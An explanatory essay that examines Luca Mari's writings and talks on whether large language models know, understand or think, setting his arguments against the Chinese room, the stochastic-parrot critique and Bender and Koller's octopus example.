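# Luca Mari on whether large language models know or understand anything

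## Who is Luca Mari, and what has he written about chatbots?

Luca Mari is an Italian professor of measurement science. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he has written and spoken to the general public about what such systems can know, understand or think. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a large language model (LLM) trained further for conversation. An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When Lavazza (2025) asked the moral philosopher Mario De Caro whether chatbots really understand, De Caro answered that there is strong disagreement about it. Mari approaches the question from measurement science, also called metrology, which studies how people obtain information by measuring and how far they can rely on it.

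### Career

Mari took a degree in physics in Milan in 1987 and a doctorate in measurement science in Turin in 1994, according to the biography on his website. He became a full professor at the Università Carlo Cattaneo (LIUC) in Castellanza, near Milan, in 2006, according to LIUC's *Luca Mari*. In 2026 he moved to the Department of Philosophy of the Università Cattolica in Milan, where he still teaches measurement science. Much of his work concerns definitions. He sits on the international working group for the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the field's reference dictionary, and presides over the Society for the Study of Measurement.

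Mari's partner in the more philosophical work is Alessandro Giordani, professor of logic and philosophy of science at the Cattolica. The two were writing together long before ChatGPT. Their first joint paper in *Publications*, Mari's list of his own work, presents a general model of measurement. They wrote it with A. Frigerio and published it in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2010. Later joint papers cover uncertainty (2012), truth in measurement (2021) and the equation that links a measured quantity to its inputs (2023).

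Artificial intelligence appears early but rarely in the same list. Mari gave a conference paper in 1994 on the concept of intelligence applied to measuring systems, and in 1995 he compiled a short annotated bibliography on natural and artificial intelligence. In 2019 he published a sole-authored article, "Intelligenza e comprensione" ("Intelligence and understanding"), which compares the natural and the artificial.

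Local journalists tend to introduce Mari as one of Italy's leading experts on AI, as SaronnoNews did in *Benvenuti nell'era delle macchine che apprendono* (2025). But at a public talk in July 2025, he made clear that he is not a specialist in the strict sense, as Mancino (2025) paraphrases him in *"Il coso" e noi. L'intelligenza artificiale secondo Luca Mari*. His publications support this, since his research papers are about measurement and most of his writing on chatbots is for newspapers and magazines. His claims about how chatbots work therefore carry no special technical authority, and his arguments about knowledge have to be judged on their reasoning.

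### The texts, from 2023 to 2026

The earliest is an interview by Giovannelli (2023), *Quando l'intelligenza artificiale arriva a ChatGPT che capisce molto il mondo*, dated 4 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT came out. Mari said that he had been using ChatGPT since the start of December, partly to write software, and that a few weeks earlier he would not have believed such a conversation possible. A technical definition of ChatGPT near the top of the interview is probably not Mari's, because Giovannelli follows it by asking how Mari would define the system "instead".

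From then on he mostly wrote with Francesco Bertolotti, a researcher at LIUC. Bertolotti's *Non-scientific articles* lists 23 pieces from 2023 to 2025 under both their names. Twelve appeared in the financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*, seven in the magazine *Varese Focus*, two in the metrology magazine *Tutto_Misure* and two on the website AI4Business. Giordani is a third author on two of the newspaper articles, one from 2024 on the complex reasoning of new chatbots and one from 2025 called "Against prejudices about chatbots". Mari's own list adds two 2024 pieces in *Tutto_Misure*, an analysis of the metrology of AI, written with Bertolotti, and the first part of an introduction to generative AI, written with Giordani and D. Petri. Because these articles are joint work, they are evidence of what Mari was willing to sign, but not necessarily of what he would have written alone.

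He has also put conversations with ChatGPT on his website, unedited and in English. In *About creating a new language* (Mari, 2023), from June of that year, he asked which language the chatbot would choose for talking to another chatbot with no human present. Two months later, in *About mistakes and biases of chatbots* (Mari, 2023), he asked whether chatbots had given up reliability for creativity. A third conversation, from February 2024, is a mock school exam. Mari wrote only the questions and prompts on these pages.

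The newspaper work led to two books, both from the publishing arm of *Il Sole 24 Ore*. *L'intelligenza artificiale di Dostoevskij* ("Dostoevsky's artificial intelligence", 2024) is mainly about human responsibility. Mari lists it as his own book, with the collaboration of Bertolotti, Giordani and Daniele Bellasio, the paper's deputy editor, but VareseNews' *L'intelligenza artificiale ci fa oscillare tra paura e speranza* (2024), a report on the launch at LIUC, calls all four men authors. The publisher's description, reprinted in VareseNews' *"L'intelligenza artificiale di Dostoevskij" alla Liuc di Castellanza* (2024), compares the arrival of generative AI to meeting aliens that we built ourselves.

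Mari and Giordani wrote the second book, *L'Intelligenza Artificiale di Platone. Il pensiero, i chatbot e noi* (2025, 139 pages), with Bellasio's collaboration. It starts from a myth in Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus, who fears that it will weaken his people's memory. Mari and Giordani continue the story 2,400 years later with a chatbot as the gift. Fabio Scalese, who reviewed the book in Spanish for the Fundación Pablo VI, says it has three parts, which cover the cultural revolution, the technology behind it, and what becomes of the idea of the human being.

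Mari also gave several talks and an interview in 2025. In the interview, *L'intelligenza artificiale ci obbliga a ripensare chi siamo* (Mancino, 2025), he answers at length in his own words. The talk of 8 July is recorded in Mancino's report, which mixes quotation and paraphrase. *Artificial intelligence between responsibility, creativity, ethics and Plato* is Bellasio's report of a presentation of the Plato book in Trento, and he is not a detached witness because he worked on the book. The slides of a lecture on 23 October, *In dialogo con un'intelligenza artificiale* (Mari, 2025), are one of the few recent texts that give Mari's views without a co-author or journalist.

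The latest item is *Pinocchio's artificial intelligence*, a session with Mari and Bellasio at the Festival dell'Economia di Trento in May 2026. It was part of a series of meetings with authors. The programme lists the two speakers but doesn't name a book or describe what they planned to argue.

### "Il coso"

Mari opened the July 2025 talk by telling the audience that he calls a chatbot *il coso* to make clear that he does not consider it a person. *Coso* is a masculine form of *cosa*, "thing", and Italians use it much as English speakers use "thingummy", for an object whose name they can't remember. They also use it, rather rudely, for a man whose name they can't remember, so the word is still slightly ambiguous in the way Mari wants to avoid.

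*Coso* is not his only term for chatbots. At the 2024 launch he called ChatGPT "a good brainstorming colleague", and the same evening he warned against handing responsibility over to "artificial things". In the October slides he writes of "artificial entities". When he calls a chatbot *coso*, he denies that it is a person but takes no position on whether it understands.

### How a chatbot produces text

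An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into tokens, turns them into numbers and passes them through the network, which computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software then picks one token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

If the text so far is "Water boils at" and each word counts as one token, the network might give "100" a probability of 0.6 and "212" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. (These figures are invented.) If the software picks "100", the network might then give "degrees" 0.8 on the second pass and "Celsius" 0.85 on the third. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.41. If the software had picked "212" instead, the most likely word after "degrees"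 would have been "Fahrenheit", because the network predicts one token at a time and bases each prediction on all the text before it.

The probabilities come from training. The network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start out random, so at first it produces gibberish. The training software feeds it text written by people and checks what probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "100" and the network gave it a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; if the network gave it 0.6, the penalty is only about 0.5. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and it repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. No one types in rules about boiling water or Italian grammar.

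Mari strongly emphasizes this last fact. In his October slides he contrasts an "Ada strategy" with an "Alan strategy". The first is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The second is named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a machine resembling a child's mind and then educate it. Mari places chatbots in the second strategy because their makers train them rather than program their behaviour line by line.

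He illustrated the point to Mancino with identical twins, one of whom gets a good education and the other a poor one. He said that today's chatbots all use the same type of network, the Transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, so the differences between them come from training. That is a simplification, since Transformers vary a good deal in size and detail, but no one can tell from the network's design alone what a chatbot will say.

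How closely machine learning resembles human learning is less clear, and Mari's emphasis has varied. In January 2023 he stressed the difference, telling Giovannelli that children look for a few general rules by asking "why?", while neural networks learn from masses of data, which makes them "cognitively alien" to us. In July 2025 he stressed the likeness, saying that these systems learn by exposure, as we learned our mother tongue. The two remarks are compatible, because a child picks up a first language largely without explicit rules and asks for explanations later.

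After only this first training, a network may respond to a question with three more questions, because many texts contain lists of questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample dialogues, and then on judgements about which of several answers is better. This further training also shapes what the chatbot refuses to say and how polite it is. Mari has pointed to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, as a set of instructions that are ethical as well as technical.

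Reasoning models, which reached the public in 2024, add another stage of training. Developers set the model problems with checkable answers and reward it when the final answer is right, and the model learns to write out intermediate steps first. If asked at what temperature water boils on top of Mont Blanc, a model that answers at once may produce "100", the most common number in such sentences. A reasoning model might first write that air pressure falls with height and that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. With those sentences in the text, a figure near 85 becomes the likely continuation. The model is still predicting tokens, but partly from tokens it has produced itself. Mari said in Trento that chatbots now follow the advice of parents and teachers to "think before you speak".

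Others reject many of the assumptions behind that phrase. Critics who call chatbots "stochastic parrots" or a grand form of autocomplete start from the same mechanism and conclude that it involves no thinking at all.

### Knowing, understanding and thinking

Italian has four common verbs for knowing and understanding. *Sapere* means to know a fact or, before another verb, to know how to do something, as in *so nuotare*, "I can swim". *Conoscere* means to know a person, place or subject by acquaintance, and its noun, *conoscenza*, is philosophers' usual word for knowledge. *Capire* is the everyday verb for understanding something, such as a joke or a proof. *Comprendere* means much the same but is more formal, and academics tend to use its noun, *comprensione*, in their debates.

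The Italian verb *sapere* can mean "to be able to" or "to know", so it is easy to slide from a small claim to a large one. *ChatGPT sa riassumere un testo* means only that ChatGPT can summarise a text, which nobody disputes. *ChatGPT sa che l'acqua bolle a 100 gradi* means that it knows that water boils at 100 degrees. In the 2023 interview, Mari asked permission to use words that normally apply to sentient beings, then said that ChatGPT "knows" a lot and that it is as if it "understood" a lot. Both verbs are in quotation marks in print. Later in the same sentence, though, ChatGPT *capisce* (understands) allusions to earlier parts of the conversation, with no quotation marks and no "as if". In the headline, ChatGPT understands the world a great deal, without any qualification.

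Some Italians object to saying that chatbots "know" things as much as to saying that they "understand" them. On a technology mailing list hosted by the Politecnico di Torino, Tesio (2023) insisted that ChatGPT knows nothing, and that saying it does strips *sapere* ("to know") of its meaning and replaces it with "to index". Beppe (2026), a contributor to the same list, made nearly the opposite complaint about *comprensione* ("understanding"), arguing that it makes little sense to declare that a machine lacks understanding "in the human sense" when nobody can say what that is.

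Whether a chatbot knows anything and whether it understands anything are separate questions. Philosophers usually start by defining knowledge as true belief held for good reasons. On that definition, a chatbot knows that water boils at 100 degrees if the statement is true (at sea level it nearly is), something in the machine amounts to a belief, and good reasons support it. Understanding can mean grasping what a statement means or grasping why it is true. A pupil with a sound textbook may know the boiling point without understanding why it changes on a mountain. Anyone can also understand the sentence "the number of stars in the galaxy is even" without knowing whether it is true. Since people can understand false sentences but cannot know them to be true, a chatbot's factual errors count against its knowledge but do not by themselves show that it fails to understand. A long run of correct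 answers would not show that it does understand, either.

In *About simulating a student-teacher relationship*, Mari (2024) takes a mock exam on the geography of Europe, playing a secondary-school pupil with ChatGPT as the teacher. He makes a similar distinction when he instructs ChatGPT to ask questions that test his understanding and "not the fact that I remember specific notions".

Thinking is different from knowing and understanding. It is the activity of working through steps towards an answer, and a person can think hard about a problem and end up neither knowing the answer nor understanding the question. Thinking is the central topic of the Plato book, and Scalese describes the issue as whether being able to converse implies being able to think. Philosophers often add that a thought must be about something, a property they call intentionality. The thought that water boils is about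 water, whereas a kettle that switches itself off at the right moment has, on most views, no thoughts about water. In his July 2025 talk, Mari mentioned intentionality and understanding separately, and said of each that we do not know whether a chatbot has it.

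## Does he think that chatbots know or understand anything?

Mari's answer is neither yes nor no. In January 2023 he said it was "as if" ChatGPT understood a lot. By July 2025 he was saying we do not know whether it understands, and he and Giordani had written a book that leaves open even whether chatbots are intelligent.

### January 2023: "as if"

Mari told Giovannelli that ChatGPT often gets things wrong, perhaps because it is still at an early stage. But he gave three reasons for his "as if": ChatGPT gives relevant answers, grasps allusions to earlier remarks and can offer examples.

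Anyone can check all three in a transcript. They are good evidence of skill with language, because a program that merely matched keywords would soon lose track of the conversation. They are weaker evidence of understanding why something is so, since a pupil can give a fitting example of a law of physics from memory. They don't show whether anything lies behind the behaviour, which the "as if" leaves open.

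Mari also said that nobody knows exactly how ChatGPT works, and that it gives one answer rather than another for statistical reasons that are hardly worth investigating. He compared this to asking a person why he has just said something and being invited to scan his brain. This counts against understanding, because we normally expect someone who understands a claim to be able to give reasons for it, although Mari did not draw that conclusion.

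By 2025 the comparison was somewhat weaker. After the presentation in Trento, Bellasio wrote that chatbots can explain how they reached an answer (the sentence is his, not Mari's). The doubt remains because a chatbot's explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer, but people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable too.

### "ChatGPT knows nothing"

Tesio's flat denial on the Nexa mailing list in February 2023 was a reply to Andrea Bolioli of the company H-FARM, not to Mari. Bolioli had already granted that LLMs "strictly speaking" know nothing, but Tesio rejected even that qualification.

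Tesio thinks the real meaning of *sapere* would have to be replaced by "to index", which is a poor substitute. An index records where things are, so it can only point to what someone has already put there, whereas a chatbot can summarise a letter written this morning and often cannot say where it got a fact. Tesio could drop "to index" and still deny that chatbots know anything, but that denial depends on what *sapere* means. If knowing requires a conscious subject who believes something, ChatGPT probably knows nothing, but people disagree about whether it does require this. Everyday Italian is less strict, since people say that a phone *sa* where it is. Tesio could fairly answer that such loose talk is harmless about phones but misleading about a machine that people consult for facts. Mari's use of quotation marks in 2023 partly addresses that worry.

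Guido Vetere replied differently in May 2026, in the same discussion as Beppe (the computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi). They were debating an open letter which said, among other things, that LLMs have no direct access to the world. Vetere asked whether we know that the earth is not flat because we have seen it or done the experiments. Most of us read it or heard it from a teacher, and he concluded that human knowledge is a social fact that passes through texts. One of the letter's supporters objected that, outside mathematics, claims are always ultimately judged against reality. That is true of a science as a whole, but hardly anyone personally checks most of what they know. So learning from texts does not by itself rule out knowledge, though a chatbot would still need good reasons for what it asserts.

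### An oral exam in geography

The mock exam of February 2024 shows how hard it is to test for understanding. Mari asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, for questions that test understanding, and it produced three suitable ones. The first was how the main features of southern Europe influence its climate and economy.

ChatGPT followed the instructions less closely when marking. On the European Union, Mari answered that after centuries of wars the countries of western Europe agreed, after the First World War, to create a union that is still incomplete. ChatGPT marked this "wrong" and gave him 4 out of 10 overall. It corrected which war he named, a matter of memory, and objected to "incomplete", a matter of opinion. It gave him no credit for explaining why the countries wanted a union, the part of the answer that showed some understanding.

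Mari then asked ChatGPT for a multiple-choice test and got three recall questions, such as which river is the longest in Europe. He asked whether these weren't just a matter of remembering facts, and ChatGPT agreed at once and proposed questions about how mountains and rivers affect climate and farming. Its agreement proves little, because his question was leading and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

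The distinction between recall and understanding is sound. A question tests recall if a remembered sentence answers it, and understanding if the pupil has to work out how one thing affects another. But the same question can test either, depending on what the pupil has read. "Why do the Alps matter for the climate?" tests only memory in someone who has memorized a paragraph that answers it, and a chatbot's training text contains many such paragraphs. To test a chatbot's understanding, one would have to change the case, for example by asking what the weather in Milan would be like if the Alps ran from north to south.

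Near the end of the conversation, Mari asked ChatGPT for the name of the country bordering Italy that he had forgotten to list. Much earlier, in his answer about the Alps, he had named France, Switzerland and Austria. ChatGPT replied "Slovenia". He had also left out San Marino and Vatican City, which border Italy but aren't in the Alps, so the right answer depended on what he had been talking about. This is the grasp of allusions that had impressed him in 2023. The example isn't conclusive, because Slovenia is also the most likely fourth name in any list of Italy's neighbours.

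### The 2025 book and the July talk

In *L'Intelligenza Artificiale di Platone*, Mari and Giordani decline to discuss whether chatbots are really intelligent. According to Scalese's review for the Fundación Pablo VI, they grant only that chatbots carry out tasks that require intelligence. They presumably mean tasks that require intelligence when people do them, because otherwise they would be conceding that chatbots are intelligent. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined the aim of AI research in similar terms in 1968.

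Mari has reservations about the term "artificial intelligence". He told Mancino that it dates from the 1950s, when ideas were not yet clear, and that one common definition, getting machines to solve complex problems, risks meaning everything and nothing. SaronnoNews reported him as saying in May 2025 that when people say "artificial intelligence", they mean machines that learn.

The third part of the book is about whether conversing implies thinking but, as Scalese describes it, the discussion then turns to whether chatbots are changing the way humans think, whether the change is for the worse, and what we can do about it. He reports no verdict on the chatbots themselves. This is consistent with VareseNews' launch announcement, *Nell'auditorium Liuc "L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone"* (2025), which says the authors were not trying to give definitive answers.

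In the July talk that Mancino reported, Mari said "we do not know" about understanding and intentionality. This is more guarded than his earlier "as if it understood", even though chatbots had improved a great deal in the meantime. Only weeks before the talk, in Trento, he had said that they now "choose logical paths" and "connect the dots". He can hold both views if working through steps is different from grasping what they mean.

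Beppe's complaint that nobody has defined understanding "in the human sense" is aimed at people who deny that chatbots understand, but it also applies to Mari, who does not explain what would count as finding out whether they do. The complaint is too strong, though, since doctors could tell measles from smallpox long before anyone could define either disease by its virus.

### From conversing to thinking

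Mari went from Descartes to Lovelace to Turing in the July talk, but Mancino's report does not set out an argument in steps. The following is a reconstruction, based on those references and on the question in the book:

1. People have taken the ability to converse sensibly as a sign of thought.
2. Chatbots now converse sensibly.
3. So either chatbots think, or conversing sensibly was a poor sign of thought.

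Descartes gave the first premise its classic form in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He wrote that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but could never arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought that a machine would need a separate part for each kind of situation, whereas reason works in all of them. He treated this ability as a sign of thought because he believed that no machine could have it, and chatbots have shown that belief to be false. A follower of Descartes must now either stop treating the ability as a sign of thought or accept that a machine can think.

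Turing supports the premise less than people often assume. In his 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In a 2023 article, Ingaliso and Mauro point out that the test assumes a human who both takes part in the conversation and judges it. The result therefore depends partly on how easily people are impressed.

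*Omini di burro. Scuole e università al Paese dei Balocchi dell'IA generativa* (2025), an essay on AI in education, rejects the premise outright. It grants that chatbots produce language in a narrow sense but denies that they can think. Its reasons include that they do not reason, cannot correct themselves and have no access to meaning, which it defines as the relation between words and something outside them. The first two reasons are outdated, since they rest on studies from 2024 and reasoning models now work through hard problems and catch many of their own mistakes. The objection about meaning is more serious because better performance would not answer it.

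The second premise is hard to dispute if conversing sensibly means replying to the point over many turns. In January 2023 Mari already found ChatGPT often indistinguishable from a human being. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's test with five-minute chats. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

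The best-known argument that conversation is poor evidence of understanding is the "Chinese room", which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man looks up the shapes of the characters and copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe. The people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this man, so a program alone is not enough for understanding. An article in ACM Queue argues similarly that LLMs cannot understand because developers train them on signs alone, and meaning is more than words and their arrangement.

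Mari's emphasis on training does not answer Searle's Chinese room argument. The man in the room could use a trained network's parameters instead of a rulebook and do the arithmetic by hand, and he would still know no Chinese. Giovannelli's interview gives the number of parameters as about 200 billion. If each parameter required one multiplication and he did one per second, he would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

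Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. They reply to Searle that the man need not understand Chinese, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain does. If anything in the room understands, they say, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand nothing. Functionalists can respond that the man would need 6,000 years for one piece of a word, and that our intuitions are a bad guide to such a case.

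But functionalism doesn't automatically imply that chatbots understand. For a Chinese speaker, the role of the word for water includes its connection to seeing water and asking for a glass of it. In a system trained only on text, the word has at most part of that role. It has more of it in systems that use cameras and other tools.

Neural networks have also attracted nearly the opposite objection to Searle's. Beppe (2023) posted a passage on the Nexa list about critics who think that true understanding needs explicit symbols, which a merely statistical system lacks. Searle's man has only explicit symbols. If both objections are right, it is hard to say what a brain has that lets it understand.

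This does not rule out that chatbots think, but it does show that a good conversation no longer settles the matter, as Cybernetic Forests' *Human Conversation* also concludes.

### Is it a conversation at all?

During the July talk, Mari spoke with ChatGPT on his phone and told the audience that this was a verbal exchange, not "a true conversation". Yet in an interview VerbanoNews had published two days earlier, he answered "Exactly" when Mancino suggested that what mattered was the typically human ability to converse. The abstract of *L'Intelligenza Artificiale di Platone. Il pensiero, i chatbot e noi* calls chatbots "conversation machines", and Mari's website presents the geography exam as a "non-edited conversation".

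Italian grammar explains part of this. In *macchine da conversazione*, *da* indicates what the machines are for, as in *macchina da scrivere* (typewriter), and a machine for conversation need not be a partner in it. But the abstract also mentions the chatbots' "capacity for dialogue", so some tension remains.

It disappears if "conversation" has two meanings. In a thin sense, two parties take turns and reply to the point. In a full sense, both also understand and mean what they say. Chatbots converse in the thin sense, but Mari says we do not know whether they converse in the full sense. This distinction weakens the argument above, because it is doubtful that conversing in the thin sense shows thought, and nobody has established that chatbots converse in the full sense, which certainly would show it.

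Mari's reason also doesn't quite support his denial. If we don't know whether a chatbot understands, we don't know whether an exchange with it is a true conversation, so we can't conclude that it isn't one. His October slides don't have this problem, because in them he writes only of "verbal exchanges" of unprecedented sophistication.

Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher of interpretation, set a different standard. In a passage quoted on the Humanist Discussion Group, an email forum, he wrote that the more genuine a conversation is, the less either partner controls it, and that nobody knows in advance what will come out of it. Some exchanges with chatbots are probably that unpredictable, but the user still has a good deal of control because they can usually order the chatbot to change the subject.

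### Being alive and responsible

Mari distinguishes people from chatbots by life and responsibility, and does not mention understanding. In the July talk, he said that we are different from machines "because we are alive". He explained that we live in time, grow old, are unique and cannot be cloned, and that we developed the idea of responsibility in order to live our finite lives well together. In the October slides, he argues similarly that our resources are limited because we are alive, so we are or should be responsible for them. He adds that artificial entities can become autonomous but remain morally "irresponsible", meaning that they cannot bear responsibility. The idea is not new for Mari, since Bertolotti lists a 2023 article the two of them wrote on why artificial intelligences can become adult but not responsible.

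Mari's argument from limited resources to responsibility is incomplete, because chatbots also depend on finite chips and electricity. His remark about cloning suggests a better version. An engineer can copy a chatbot and restore it after a failure, so it doesn't stand to lose anything in the way that a person with one life does. But a cat also has only one life, and nobody holds cats responsible, so being alive may be necessary for responsibility but can't be enough.

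Chatbots may well be unable to bear responsibility because they lack understanding. VareseNews quoted Mari's warning at the 2024 launch about "artificial things", and its reporter added that such things lack the capacity *di intendere e di volere*, to understand and to will, which Italian criminal law requires to hold anyone responsible. On that account, one has to know whether a chatbot understands before deciding whether it can be responsible. Mari avoids that question by basing his argument on whether a chatbot is alive.

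His argument therefore replaces the question about understanding instead of answering it, since a chatbot might understand perfectly well and still have nothing to lose. Mari seems content with this, because he holds that artificial intelligences oblige us to ask who we are, not who they are. In Bellasio's account of Trento, Giordani explained that people once believed physical strength set them apart, and later believed that thinking did. Bellasio named responsibility as what still sets them apart. That comes close to admitting that humans are no longer the only ones who think, which the book avoids saying.

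Our being alive may also explain why the question feels so pressing. Benanti (2026), in *La linea invalicabile che separa la macchina dall'essere umano*, describes a little girl who worries every morning that her blanket will be lonely. He argues that we project an inner life onto things because we are alive ourselves. Relatedly, Mari said that ChatGPT feels psychologically closer to us than a search engine because it keeps track of the conversation. That closeness is a reason to distrust our impression that a chatbot understands, but it doesn't affect who is responsible. A doctor who signs a report drafted by a chatbot has to answer for it, whether or not the chatbot understood anything in it.

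## Do his arguments refute the claim that chatbots are parrots or autocomplete?

Mari's arguments refute the claim only in part. People who call a chatbot a parrot or a grand form of autocomplete usually mean that it predicts the next word and does nothing more, and that it therefore understands nothing. Mari has reasonable replies to the claim that it does nothing more. He has much less to say against the claim that it understands nothing, as expected given his view that we do not know whether chatbots understand.

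### The critics' case

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data. It follows the probabilities of how words combine, they wrote, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

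The argument behind those last words appeared a year earlier, in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They separate the form of language, the marks and sounds that anyone can observe, from its meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker intends to communicate by it. Understanding "It's cold in here" means working out from the words what the speaker intends, which may be that someone should shut the window. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

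Their best-known example is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict what B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. A notices nothing wrong while they chat about daily life. Even when A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply with something like "Cool idea" without raising suspicion. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and can't give any useful advice.

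The octopus example contains a prediction and a point about concepts. The prediction is that a system with only text will fail once the situation is new enough. It has not held up well, since anyone can tell a present-day chatbot about the bear and the sticks and get sensible advice. A defender of Bender and Koller can say this is because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's small talk. That is probably right, but it also means that enough text can make up for never having seen a bear, at least for giving useful answers. The point about concepts is that the octopus means nothing by its replies even when they satisfy A. Good answers don't count against this point, just as they don't count against Searle's Chinese room argument.

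A similar objection appears in *Esplorazioni digitali informarsi intelligentemente con l'intelligenza artificiale*, a text from CORSI, the cooperative behind Swiss public broadcasting in Italian. CORSI says ChatGPT knows how words combine but not the objects and experiences they refer to, like a woman who has listened to many conversations but never left home. It suggests asking for a recipe for *sghiribiciaccola*, a nonsense word. ChatGPT replied that it does not give recipes that use endangered species, whereas a cook would have asked what the word meant. Still, such a woman would know quite a lot about the world from what she had heard, and CORSI adds that calling ChatGPT stupid would be a mistake.

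### Does Mari answer the critics by name?

Mari uses neither *pappagallo stocastico* ("stochastic parrot") nor *autocompletamento* ("autocomplete") in his 2023 and 2025 interviews or in the slides of his two 2025 lectures. Two joint articles have titles closer to the dispute: "Against prejudices about chatbots" (2025, with Giordani) and "ChatGPT can write about many things but has never seen them" (2023), as Bertolotti lists them in English. The 2025 title does not specify the prejudices, so it is not evidence that the article replies to Bender.

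The 2023 title states one of the critics' premises, that ChatGPT had no experience of the things it wrote about. Few people would dispute this, since the ChatGPT of early 2023 took in only text. To conclude that it understood nothing, the critics also need the premise that words get their meaning only through such experience, which the title does not include. People blind from birth can explain which colours clash and why traffic lights are red, although they have other senses to connect their words to the world.

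Any reply therefore has to come from arguments Mari made for another purpose, mostly to explain to a general audience why chatbots are new.

### Trained, not programmed

*Intelligenza artificiale e formazione* (Mari, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026), a nine-author article on education, turns Mari's contrast between programming (the "Ada strategy") and training (the "Alan strategy") into three stages. To find out why a typewriter has gone wrong, one examines its physical parts; for a word processor, one reads the program. Neither is enough for a chatbot, because its behaviour comes mostly from parameters that no one wrote.

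Their example is translation. No one knows a general procedure for translating English into Italian, so programmers who tried to write one got disappointing results. According to SaronnoNews, Mari explained that hand-written rules could not handle exceptions and ambiguity. Systems that learned from large amounts of text instead of grammars now often translate very well.

This is a good answer to people who say that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to do, but Bender and her colleagues do not say that. Their stochastic parrot learns word patterns from data, so it already follows the Alan strategy, and real parrots learn by exposure too. Mari's contrast explains why chatbots do better than the older software, but it does not show whether they have learned anything besides word patterns.

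He told Giovannelli that children look for general rules, while networks learn from masses of data. He said people need rules because they can store relatively little. This contrast even helps the critics, because if a network can rely on remembered cases, it needs rules less, and a system that relies on remembered cases is fairly close to a parrot.

### Brains, twins and mother tongues

Mari's comparison with the brain is a stronger argument against the autocomplete claim. He told Mancino in 2025 that calling ChatGPT an algorithm or a neural network is "reductive". He compared it to describing a person only by the structure of their brain, when what the person does depends above all on their experiences.

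The comparison counts against the claim that chatbots do "nothing more" than predict the next word. A biologist can truthfully describe a mathematician as a mass of cells that exchange signals, but the mathematician may still be proving a theorem. Likewise, a chatbot can predict the next word and also be doing something that deserves another description. But we can't infer from this which other description is correct. A pocket calculator is more than an electronic circuit, since it adds, but hardly anyone thinks it understands sums.

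Mari's example of the identical twins does little to refute the claim. A critic can accept that training matters more than architecture, because two parrots from different homes also say different things. "Autocomplete" describes what developers train a model to do, not how they build the network. The critic will say that if training is what matters, then it matters that the model was trained to guess the next word. Mari needs an example of training that rewards something other than guessing the next word.

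His comparison with learning a mother tongue by exposure, which Mancino reports, is weaker. In slides for a lecture on AI in medicine, Bender says that babies need interaction to learn a language, and that hearing it on television or radio is not enough. An experiment that Patricia Kuhl and colleagues published in 2003 supports her. Nine-month-old American babies learned to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart by playing with a Mandarin speaker, but not from recordings of the same speaker.

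Kuhl's experiment shows that the likeness between how chatbots and children learn is only partial. Developers later give chatbots a kind of feedback by rating their answers, but nobody points at a dog for them and says "dog". The experiment doesn't prove that exposure can never be enough for a machine, because the babies were learning sounds rather than meanings, and a chatbot gets vastly more text than any child hears.

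### Alice's brothers and sisters

The slides of a March 2025 lecture, *Chatting with an AI…* (Mari, 2025), contain the example of different training that Mari needs. His name is on the last slide. He asked three OpenAI models a puzzle in Italian: if Alice has two brothers and three sisters, how many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is four, because Alice is also their sister.

GPT-4o answered three, explaining that these were "Alice and the other two sisters", so it had kept the number in the question but counted Alice as one of the three. One would expect this kind of mistake from a parrot, though people in a hurry make it too. GPT-4.5 answered four, explaining that Alice has to be added to her three sisters. The reasoning model o1 also answered four, after working out that the family had six children.

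GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, and it gave its answer before its explanation, so the reasoning stage of training does not account for its answer. Mari shows only one reply from each model, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Researchers had been using similar puzzles to expose chatbots' mistakes since 2024, so developers may have trained later models on them. A better test would vary the numbers and the wording. If Alice has *M* sisters, each of her brothers has *M* + 1. A model that reliably gets this right for unusual values of *M* is not just repeating an answer.

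The same slides explain why reasoning models might differ from autocomplete. In training by imitation, the software compares the model's response with a known correct response and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. In training by trial and error, it scores the response and adjusts the model to raise the score.

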